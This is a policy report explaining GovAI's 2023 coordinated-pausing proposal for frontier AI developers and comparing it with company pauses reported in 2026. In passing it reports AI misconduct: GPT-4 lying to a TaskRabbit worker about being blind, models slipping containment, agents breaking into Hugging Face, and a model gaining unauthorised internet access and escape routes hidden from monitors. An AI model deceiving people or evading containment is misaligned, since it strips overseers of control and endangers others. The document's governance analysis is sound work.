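# Coordinated Pausing: The Centre for the Governance of AI's Four Variants for Frontier AI Developers

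## What the 2023 proposal set out to solve

Coordinated pausing is a proposed safety arrangement among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. When a test shows that one company's model could help to cause severe harm, that company stops work on it and its rivals stop work on similar models. Work resumes only once the developers understand the danger and have put safeguards in place. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, proposed the idea in *Coordinated pausing* in September 2023. They did so because developers had begun to test their models for dangerous abilities, but nobody had settled what should happen if a model failed.

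### Testing a model for danger

A company trains a large language model with a great deal of data and computing power, then finds out what the model can do. Alaga and Schuett assume that new abilities can emerge this way without anyone intending or predicting them, though they acknowledge a then-recent paper that cast doubt on this. Some of those abilities might be harmful, such as finding security holes in software or manipulating people.

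A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon. The main introduction to the subject in 2023 was *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. It lists nine kinds of capability a model might have: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. The paper is concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

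They also separated what a model can do from what it tends to do, and left the second to a different kind of test, the alignment evaluation. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions. A model can therefore fail a dangerous-capability evaluation even if it has never misbehaved.

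Beth Barnes explained how such a test works in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023). She led ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, now called METR. Her team considered the easiest route by which an AI system might seize power and turned the hardest steps into tasks. One task was to take a credit card and set up a server running a copy of the model. When the model got stuck, the testers asked whether slightly better tools would have got it through. If so, they supplied the tools and tried again. The model had no good way to browse the web, so a person browsed on its instructions. Sometimes a tester chose the most promising of several options the model had generated, or corrected an invented fact and let it carry on. The team gave this help to leave a margin of error, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

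The danger threshold, the result at which a model counts as having failed, was much less settled. Barnes's working threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself without human help if no human resisted, for instance by copying itself to a new server and earning the money to pay for it. But when her interviewer asked what would lead her team to tell a company not to release a model, she said they were still working that out. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for public oversight of the most capable models, described the evaluation methods of the time as early-stage and largely bespoke, qualitative probing.

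### What the tests had found by September 2023

OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to GPT-4 before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the evaluators connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They then examined whether this agent, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding traces on a server. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit (an odd-jobs site) to get help with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

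ARC Evals found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. It also tested Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2 and, according to Alaga and Schuett, found no sufficiently dangerous capabilities in them either.

The GPT-4 result was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks being tested) and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which had a longer context length and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and tests of the released version. Tests in other areas gave less clear-cut answers. Testers whom OpenAI engaged to probe GPT-4 for help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons found that it cut some research by several hours compared with a search engine, but they could not get it to engineer new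 biochemical substances. Whether saving several hours counts as a failed evaluation depends on the threshold chosen.

If ARC Evals had found the opposite, no rule would have specified what anyone should do next. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to delay or pause training after sufficiently worrying results, but this advice was not binding. They also addressed it only to the developer whose model had produced the results, so its competitors could have carried on.

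### Why one failure concerns the rivals

Alaga and Schuett limit their scheme to frontier developers, the companies that build models close to or beyond the most capable existing ones. They take their definition of a frontier model from Shevlane and colleagues, who also require the model to differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities. Novelty matters because researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. Shevlane and colleagues call their definition loose and acknowledge that working out the "average capabilities" of the best models takes many judgement calls. Companies can also join or leave the group of frontier developers as the frontier moves. Alaga and Schuett most often have in mind Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023.

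One reason to involve rivals is that a dangerous ability found in one company's model may well be present in another's if the two companies use comparable architectures, training data and amounts of computing power. Alaga and Schuett think most developers would hold back a model that had failed, but they worry that competitors would go on deploying similar models, or scale them up and make them even more dangerous.

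This reasoning seems plausible, but Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits of their scheme. There is also some tension in the reasoning, because the less predictably abilities emerge, the less a failure in one model reveals about similar models. It still reveals something, and a rival that has not run the test has little other evidence. How strong this evidence is depends on how close two models must be to count as similar, which Alaga and Schuett do not define.

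The other reason to coordinate is competition. A developer that pauses alone gives up revenue and market position and withholds only its own model, while rivals keep their customers and schedules. Alaga and Schuett point to Google, which announced after OpenAI released ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. OpenAI wrote in its account of GPT-4 that it feared racing between developers could lower safety standards. It had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4, and forecasters it recruited predicted that another six months' delay would ease the race, which suggests that restraint by one company has some value. But a lone developer cannot make the others wait, which matters a good deal if their models have the same dangerous ability.

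### What the experts had agreed to

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey as evidence that people in the field took all this seriously. In it, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should run dangerous-capability evaluations, and 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), also came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Schuett was its first author. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and the survey's "AGI labs" were companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly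 disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The evaluation statement had a mean score of 1.9, and no respondent disagreed with it. The pausing statement had a mean of 1.6. Respondents from the labs, which would have had to do the pausing, gave it a lower mean score than the other respondents (1.4 against 1.9), but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

The team chose respondents for their expertise, availability and willingness to take part, not at random, and concedes that the list probably leaned towards experts it already knew. In the comparisons between groups, 25 respondents counted as lab staff, 13 as academics and 13 as members of civil society. Few came from fields such as aviation or nuclear safety, where stopping work after a bad test has a longer history. The percentages therefore reflect the views of a small community that was already concerned about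 these risks, and are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general or the companies' executives think.

The wording probably raised agreement too. The full statement was "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and each respondent decided what "sufficiently" meant. Someone who would pause at the first sign of trouble could therefore agree as strongly as someone who would pause only on the brink of disaster. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract phrasing raised agreement across the survey. They also did not ask respondents for their reasons or specify whether a statement applied now or several years later.

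A bigger problem for the proposal is that the pausing statement is about a lab stopping its own work. None of the 50 statements was about stopping because a competitor's model had failed, and those that involved rivals had a mixed reception. The idea that labs should notify one another before deploying powerful models ranked last, with a mean of 0.4. Letting researchers from other labs scrutinise a model before deployment scored 0.7. But respondents strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs (1.7), and a failed evaluation looks more like a near miss than a product launch.

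On balance, the survey supports sharing bad news and an individual pause by a developer whose own model has failed. It does not show support for a coordinated pause by the other developers, and Schuett and colleagues listed the feasibility of coordinated pausing as an open question. Participants at a workshop they held alongside the survey said one likely obstacle was that a lab might accept lower profits for more safety only if the other labs did the same.

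### Not a moratorium, and not a company policy

Two other ideas about stopping AI development were circulating in 2023. The better known was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They wanted the pause to be verifiable, but as Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter did not explain how verification would work.

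Both proposals involve many companies stopping at once, but the letter's pause would have begun immediately, whatever evaluations had found, and applied to every training run above a fixed level of capability. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, developers continue until a model fails an evaluation, then stop work on that model and similar ones until a safety threshold is met. The process repeats at the next failure.

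As of September 2023, ARC Evals had not found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 or Claude, so on those findings the scheme would not have required a pause, while the letter's signatories wanted all larger training runs halted. The two sides disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories held that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable. Alaga and Schuett let development continue until there is evidence of danger, so their scheme depends far more on the quality of the tests.

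The other idea was a policy that one company adopts for itself. Anthropic published its first on 19 September 2023, eleven days before the date on Alaga and Schuett's paper. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to scale outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level of risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* uses "scaling" to mean making its systems more capable, through either more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic compared the exercise to building an aeroplane while flying it, and left the higher risk levels undefined for the time being.

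Such a policy has a trigger tied to what models can do, which the open letter lacked. But Anthropic adopted its policy "unilaterally", in its own word, so it does not bind other developers, and a failed test at another company does not trigger it. Anthropic hoped that every frontier developer would adopt something similar. Even if they all had, each would have been testing its own models against its own thresholds, and a failure at one company would not necessarily have stopped work at another.

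### Two questions and four variants

Alaga and Schuett ask how frontier developers can coordinate to pause when one of them discovers that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and how desirable and feasible such a scheme would be. They don't specify the danger threshold, but say it should be high because a pause is so intrusive. They add that the scheme may be appropriate only where remedies after the fact would come too late.

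"Coordinated Pausing" answers the first question with a five-step procedure, from evaluation to resumption, which developers could put into practice in four ways. Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitment and have no legal duty, so only public pressure would push them to stop. Under a pausing agreement, they sign a contract to pause in stated conditions. With a mutual auditor, one outside body tests several developers' models, tells all the developers when any model fails, and decides when work may resume. Under a pausing requirement, the law requires developers to have their models tested and to pause after a failure, with a regulator overseeing them.

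## The five steps all four variants share

All four variants follow the same five steps: evaluation, individual pause, notification and coordinated pause, investigation, and resumption. They differ mainly in who does each job. In practice the steps overlap, because the investigation should start as soon as anyone discovers the dangerous capability.

The paper does not define four terms that the procedure depends on: the danger threshold, the safety threshold, a "similar" model and "related" research. Alaga and Schuett list all four among the questions for further work. Their procedure is therefore an outline that two companies could both claim to follow while doing very different things.

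### Step 1: evaluation

The procedure starts by testing a frontier model with a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which it either passes or fails. The developer could write and run the evaluations itself, or have an outside organisation such as ARC Evals, Apollo Research or a university centre do both. They could also split the work, with the outside organisation writing the evaluations and the developer running them.

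Testing takes time, and developers want to release their models quickly, so Alaga and Schuett expect some of them to skip it. By default, nobody would check whether a developer had tested its models. A developer could set up a whistleblower programme so that employees who learn of a decision not to test could tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. It could also give an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. A company that never tests its models might still come under public pressure to pause once its rivals have paused.

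A bigger problem in 2023 was that most of the tests did not exist. Alaga and Schuett knew of ready-to-use evaluations only for power-seeking behaviour, where a model tries to gain and keep power its developers did not intend it to have. Researchers were working on tests for deception, manipulation and situational awareness. For developing weapons and exploiting software flaws, Alaga and Schuett knew only of the exploratory probing that OpenAI had commissioned for GPT-4.

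This has partly changed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network in a controlled environment. They consider it the best public proxy for the abilities described in developers' cyber thresholds, though not a direct estimate of how well a real attack would go. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

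A test can also be too easy to fail. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that many evaluations cover tasks far below the level of catastrophe. For example, OpenAI's illustrative tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks check whether a model stays in the company's "low" risk category. Such a test is useful for ruling out danger, but a model that fails it may still be far from dangerous, so failing it would be a poor reason to stop work at several companies.

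### Step 2: the individual pause

After every failed evaluation, the developer should stop four kinds of activity:

- **Development.** The developer halts training runs in progress and delays scheduled ones, both for the failed model and for similar models of its own. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers.
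- **Deployment.** It does not release the failed model or similar ones. Alaga and Schuett think it would be inconsistent to stop developing a model but still allow its release.
- **Access to similar models already released.** It restricts who can use them. This is possible only if the models run on computers that the developer controls and customers send in their requests. Nobody can recall a model that is free to download, so participating developers should not open-source frontier models.
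- **Publication of related research.** It holds back findings that would help others to build models with similar capabilities quickly.

Restricting access is probably the most expensive of these, because it takes a product away from paying customers. It is also easy to overlook, because the paper's overview of the four variants lists only development, deployment and related research.

Alaga and Schuett write that developers "arguably" should also stop doing the related research, not just stop publishing it, but that they are "less certain about that". A developer that continues the research privately could come out of the pause with better methods ready to use, which would defeat much of the purpose. But stopping may also prevent it from running the experiments it needs to understand what went wrong.

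One possible solution is to restrict research by its purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training such a model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the announcement, Anthropic will still use the model for safety and security research during those two weeks if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The rule applies whether or not a model has failed a test, and it limits the use of one model rather than a whole line of research. But it is more workable than a ban on "related research" because a company knows which model its staff are using.

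The developer itself carries out the individual pause. Nobody can force it to pause unless a contract or the law requires it to. Alaga and Schuett repeat the advice of Shevlane and colleagues that developers should plan for pauses by lining up other projects for idle computers and by not promising release dates.

The hardest part of this step is deciding what counts as failure. Alaga and Schuett want a high danger threshold, but they also want to avoid false negatives, meaning dangerous models that do not trigger a pause. These aims conflict, and they do not specify how to balance them. They also do not specify whether a model "fails a set of evaluations" when it fails one test in the set, most of them or all of them.

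Companies have since written their own thresholds but have not agreed on common ones. In a 2025 count by METR, cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine of twelve published company safety policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The thresholds vary widely. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected from it, so a model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

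Crossing many of these thresholds triggers stronger safeguards rather than a pause. But the differences between companies' thresholds would matter a lot for coordinated pausing. If the same result would count as a failure at one company and a pass at another, the second company has an obvious reason to question why it should stop.

### Step 3: notification and the coordinated pause

The other developers cannot pause until they hear about the failure. Alaga and Schuett describe three ways to inform them. The developer could tell them directly, for example by email. It could make the failure public through a blog post, a social media post or an entry in a database of AI incidents. Or it could tell a third party, which would then tell the others. The third party might be an auditor, a regulator, the Frontier Model Forum or the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies,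 academics and civil society.

An email to other developers is quick, but competitors would be discussing when to stop work, which may raise antitrust problems. A public announcement reaches developers that have not joined any scheme, but it tells potential attackers that a dangerous model exists. Telling developers through a third party may avoid some of the antitrust problems, though an auditor would need each developer's permission to pass on the news.

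Alaga and Schuett do not specify what the message should contain. A rival has to work out which of its own models are similar to the failed one, and Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data and computing power. Developers often keep these details secret, and the paper elsewhere advises companies not to share commercially sensitive information if they can avoid it. A message that is safe to send may therefore be too vague to act on. A third party with access to both models could compare them without showing either company the other's secrets, which seems a better argument for involving one than speed or convenience.

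Once notified, the other developers should apply the same restrictions to their own similar models and related research. The extent of the coordinated pause depends almost entirely on how "similar" is interpreted. A broad interpretation would stop nearly all frontier development, much like the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute's signatories wanted, while a narrow one could let every rival find some difference that exempts it.

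The European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced AI models, which appears in *AI Act Documents*, has a working test for a related question. It lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model with an acceptable level of risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. No known difference between the models may materially raise the risk, and the developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

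This test could be reversed, so that a model counts as similar if it does at least as well as the failed model on the relevant capabilities. But the EU test requires a developer to know the reference model well. Under the code, a company counts as knowing its own models this well, but it counts as knowing another model this well only if it has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). A rival would almost never know that much about a failed model.

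The EU code also works far more slowly than a coordinated pause. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, developers that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the assessments they skipped.

A different approach is to compare what models do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

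similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Calculating the score requires only the models' answers, not their designs, so an outsider could apply it to a model that a company keeps on its own servers. However, Goel and colleagues developed the measure for multiple-choice questions, and two models might make the same mistakes in an exam but differ in whether they can help someone build a weapon. The measure could help decide which models to test first, but it would not settle which ones to pause.

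### Step 4: investigation

The investigation starts from the failed model and its test results. It should end with an explanation of the failure, a safer model and suitable controls on its use. Alaga and Schuett set out four tasks:

- **Contain the model.** The developer isolates it, for example by cutting the computers it runs on off from other networks, and works harder to prevent leaks and theft. In future this may require security strong enough to keep out nation states.
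- **Find out why it failed.** This could involve more tests of its behaviour, or interpretability research, which examines a model's inner workings. The authors doubt that interpretability is practical during a pause, because it takes so long.
- **Make it safer.** The developer trains the model further, using feedback from people or from another AI system. Existing techniques may not be enough.
- **Put safety controls in place.** The developer might release the model in stages, limit who can use it and for what, or deny it access to the internet.

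The developer whose model failed is responsible for most of this work. An independent auditor that ran the original tests would often be well placed to explain the result, and the developer could bring in other auditors to repeat the tests. Alaga and Schuett do not think it politically feasible for rival developers to help, because of antitrust and confidentiality concerns. Rivals should improve the safety of their own models where appropriate. A third party should probably oversee the whole investigation.

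During the individual pause in step 2, the developer stops fine-tuning the failed model, but in step 4 it may fine-tune the same model to make it safer. The obvious solution to this conflict is an exception for safety training, but someone would have to decide what qualifies, which is hard when some safety techniques also make models more capable.

More testing can also be risky. Business Standard reports that in September 2026, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation for most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The kind of investigation that Alaga and Schuett describe needs further evaluations to explain the failure and show that the model has improved. If a model might break out of its test environment, the developer has to contain it before doing anything else, which may prolong the pause.

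### Step 5: resumption

Developers restart their paused work once they reach the safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett describe the danger and safety thresholds as "two sides of the same coin", but suggest that it might make sense to set the safety threshold higher. A model would then need to do more than pass the test it failed, and might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests before work resumes.

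Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer pauses because its model completes half the tasks in a test of hacking ability. If the thresholds for pausing and resuming were the same, the developer could resume as soon as the model completed slightly less than half. Small changes in the model, or luck in the testing, could then make the developer pause and resume repeatedly. A stricter rule might require the model to complete less than a fifth of the tasks and to do similarly badly in new hacking tests. The new tests matter because further training may have removed the behaviour that the original test measured without removing the underlying ability.

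Alaga and Schuett do not say how well a developer must understand a dangerous capability before resuming, or which precautions are adequate. They expect whoever makes that decision to weigh technical, social and organisational factors case by case, and to need some discretion. Developers could decide individually or together (perhaps by voting), or a third party could decide for them. A vote might raise antitrust concerns. If each developer decides alone, the rivals will probably want to resume before the developer whose model failed.

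It is also unclear what a rival has to show before it can resume. A model with similar specifications to the failed one may still pass the same evaluation. Letting that rival resume early seems reasonable and would encourage companies to test promptly, but the paper has no rule for this case and sets no maximum length for a pause.

Company policies have also been unclear about when a pause should end. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's promise to delay or pause development "in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained a dangerous capability. The assessment found no explicit threshold for pausing and no explanation of how much mitigation would be enough.

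If each developer decided for itself when to resume, it would judge its own readiness, as Anthropic is doing with its next model. Anthropic moved the start of the model's main training run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will postpone the run again if it judges in January that the improvements are insufficient. The delay is not an individual pause in Alaga and Schuett's sense, because no failed test or security incident prompted it.

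### What a pause is meant to achieve

Alaga and Schuett expect pausing to have six benefits. It would stop developers from scaling up dangerous models, keep such models from reaching the public, and give safety research more time. It would also slow a race in which companies cut corners, make other safety policies politically easier, and give developers a reason to invest in safety to avoid pauses. They say these expectations rest mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations".

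Some of the expectations are better supported than others. If an evaluation catches a dangerous model and developers comply, it follows almost directly that they will not scale it up or release it. The argument about research is also fairly strong, because safety researchers had often worked with theory or toy models, and a pause would let them study a real model with a dangerous capability. However, only the developer and people it gives access to could study the failed model.

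Alaga and Schuett warn against overstating the political benefit, because policymakers would probably already be worried if frontier models were failing these tests.

Pausing could create both good and bad incentives. A developer can avoid an individual pause by making its models safer or by making its tests easier to pass. However careful it is, it cannot prevent a rival's model from failing. This gives it a reason to share what it knows about safety, the effect hoped for in *Coordinated Pausing*, but also a reason to stay out of the scheme.

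### False alarms and missed dangers

A developer may also have to pause because a test was wrong. Alaga and Schuett give no error rates, so the figures below are an illustration, not an estimate and not part of their paper. Suppose that each test has a probability *a* of failing a model that is not in fact dangerous. The probability that a single test avoids this mistake is 1 − *a*. If the tests' errors are independent, the probability that all *N* tests avoid it is (1 − *a*)^*N*. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore:

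1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*

A developer that tests four models a year and stops only for its own failures could have to stop over any of those four models. If it must also stop for the failures of four rivals, each testing four models a year, it could have to stop over any of 20.

| False-alarm rate per test | Own tests only (*N* = 4) | Own and rivals' tests (*N* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4% | about 18% |
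| 5% | about 19% | about 64% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate per model, joining the scheme raises the yearly risk of a needless pause from about one in 25 to nearly one in five. With a 5% rate, a needless pause becomes more likely than not. A 5% rate is plausible. If each model takes five independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and fails overall by failing any one of them, the rate per model is about 4.9%.

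These figures are for the case where every rival's model counts as similar, so a narrower definition would reduce them. Repeating a failed test before notifying rivals would reduce them much more. If a false alarm had to occur twice, independently, the 18% in the table would fall to about 0.2%. However, repeating the test would delay the warning to rivals when the danger is real.

Developers could also reduce false alarms by raising the danger threshold, but then more models with dangerous capabilities would pass. Passing a dangerous model may be the worse mistake. A false alarm loses the developer revenue and time, but further testing can correct it. When a test misses a dangerous capability, nobody pauses, notifies anyone or investigates, and the developer may release the model with more confidence than if it had never run the test.

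Coordination offers some protection against tests that miss a danger. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous capability, and each company's test has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five pause when any one test detects the capability, it goes unnoticed only if every test misses it, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. Even if a higher threshold doubled each test's miss rate to 40%, the chance that all five would miss it would be only about 1%. This is a reason to combine a fairly high danger threshold with prompt notification, provided that the models do share the capability.

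It also depends on the tests' errors being independent. If each test had a 1% error rate and the errors were perfectly correlated, the yearly chance of any false alarm among the 20 tests would fall from 18% to 1%. But all 20 would then give a false alarm at once, and people would probably take the agreement as confirmation. The chance that five tests with a 20% miss rate would all miss the same danger would rise from 0.03% to 20%, so the developers would get no extra protection from one another's tests.

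Real tests would fall somewhere in between, and there is some reason to worry about correlation. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading language models became more alike as the models grew more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Neither finding comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, but if several companies used similar AI judges to mark them, the judges could easily make the same mistake about the same kind of model. Using one auditor with one set of tests would make the results more consistent, but also make it more likely that all the companies miss the same danger.

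## Variant one: voluntary pausing under public pressure

Voluntary pausing relies on public pressure alone. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to publish the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations, for example in a short summary report, before releasing a frontier model or publishing related research. This gives other researchers a "public commentary period" to study the results and raise concerns. If the concerns are serious, people may press the developer and its rivals to pause. Each company decides for itself whether to pause and for how long.

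Nobody monitors whether a developer tested its model properly, published everything it found or kept to a pause it had announced. The main check is that an employee might speak out. A regulator might also ask questions, but only in individual cases. In 2023, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law.

In a slightly firmer version, a developer makes a soft commitment. It might publish a blog post promising to evaluate its frontier models and to pause if anyone discovers dangerous capabilities in any frontier model, including a rival's. The promise is not legally binding, but critics can publicly hold the company to it. The closest example Alaga and Schuett cite from 2023 is a Google DeepMind post about dangerous-capability evaluations. They thought it promising but vague, because it did not specify tests, set thresholds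 or commit the company to pausing.

### Why it is the easiest variant

Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pausing the most feasible of the four variants because it closely resembles what companies were already doing in 2023. It requires no contract or new law, and little extra paperwork.

Voluntary pausing is also flexible. After a model fails its tests, its developer can carry on if the model turns out to be less dangerous than feared, or do more than pause if it turns out to be more dangerous. Public expectations can also change faster than a contract or a statute, and Alaga and Schuett think a single incident might cause enough outcry to put real pressure on companies.

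The same flexibility lets a company choose not to pause. Money, prestige and national interest may outweigh public disapproval, especially when the stakes are high, such as when a new model looks very profitable. Public pressure may also fade if pauses are rare and the media move on, and developers may try to turn opinion against pausing.

### What the public cannot see

Publishing a bad result exposes a company to criticism it cannot predict, so some companies may prefer not to publish. If they do publish, the debate may become political and have little to do with safety. Developers will also test in different ways and pause for different reasons, and a company can, deliberately or not, design its own tests so that its models stay below the danger threshold. Alaga and Schuett warn that a single developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm.

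Confidential deployments are a further problem, which Alaga and Schuett do not discuss. A developer may supply a model to a single client under a private contract. The public is unlikely to learn of this, so nobody will ask for the evaluation results or press for a pause. If such contracts bring in a large share of a developer's income, as seems plausible, the developer will be most tempted to take risks with the deployments that outsiders know least about. Requiring developers to disclose private deployments would solve much of this problem, but it would also make the voluntary variant more like regulation.

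Alaga and Schuett conclude that they would "strictly prefer" any of the other three variants to voluntary pausing, which they see as a stopgap. In the meantime, they want independent researchers and civil society organisations to press developers to evaluate their models, publish the results and pause when necessary, while campaigning for binding commitments and eventually for laws. They hope enough public pressure will make the stronger variants feasible.

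### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 there were no real pauses to judge this by. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them announced or made at least seven.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | Trigger | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Incidents during internal use | Nothing at the time |
| July–August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | A break-in by its agents, then worrying test results | Nothing at the time |
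| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Dangerous-capability evaluation | The model's abilities, through planned outside tests, but not the pause |
| September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Incident involving a research model | Very little |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | Whether the model went on sale |
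| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic: hacking tests and some training | Incidents during testing | Nothing at the time; an outside review of the incidents was planned |
| November | Anthropic: start of the next model's main training run | Precaution | Nothing without access to the company |

In every case, the company itself decided when to stop and when to start again. There is no evidence that a rival paused in response.

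### OpenAI's pauses from July to September

OpenAI disclosed the first of these pauses in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. The company had let some staff use a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes got round the restrictions meant to contain it, which OpenAI's existing evaluations had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's work as a whole and then restored limited access.

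By the time OpenAI published this account, the model had been back in use for several weeks, so it was too late for rivals to pause in response or for outsiders to argue that OpenAI was resuming too soon. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model will do. This is a particular problem for voluntary pausing because the public commentary period depends on published test results, and readers have little to object to if the tests miss the problem.

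The second pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of this incident and early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, was dangerously good at hacking. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

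During its pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research, and work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). The pause was therefore much narrower than the individual pause in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which would also cover similar models and restrict access to those already released. Neither of OpenAI's August announcements mentions withdrawing a released model from customers.

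The pause still had drawbacks for OpenAI, which wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August after deciding for itself that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI's September pause, which followed a research model's unauthorised internet access, lasted 11 days. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found several ways out. OpenAI said it had closed these and had found no easy route to the internet that agents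 could also hide from its monitors.

Outsiders could only partly check this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The review shows that outside experts can find problems a company has missed, but it does not confirm that OpenAI was ready to resume on 1 October.

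### Astra crosses OpenAI's own threshold

Of these cases, OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to the sequence Alaga and Schuett had in mind. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High", the level below.

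On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before from internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

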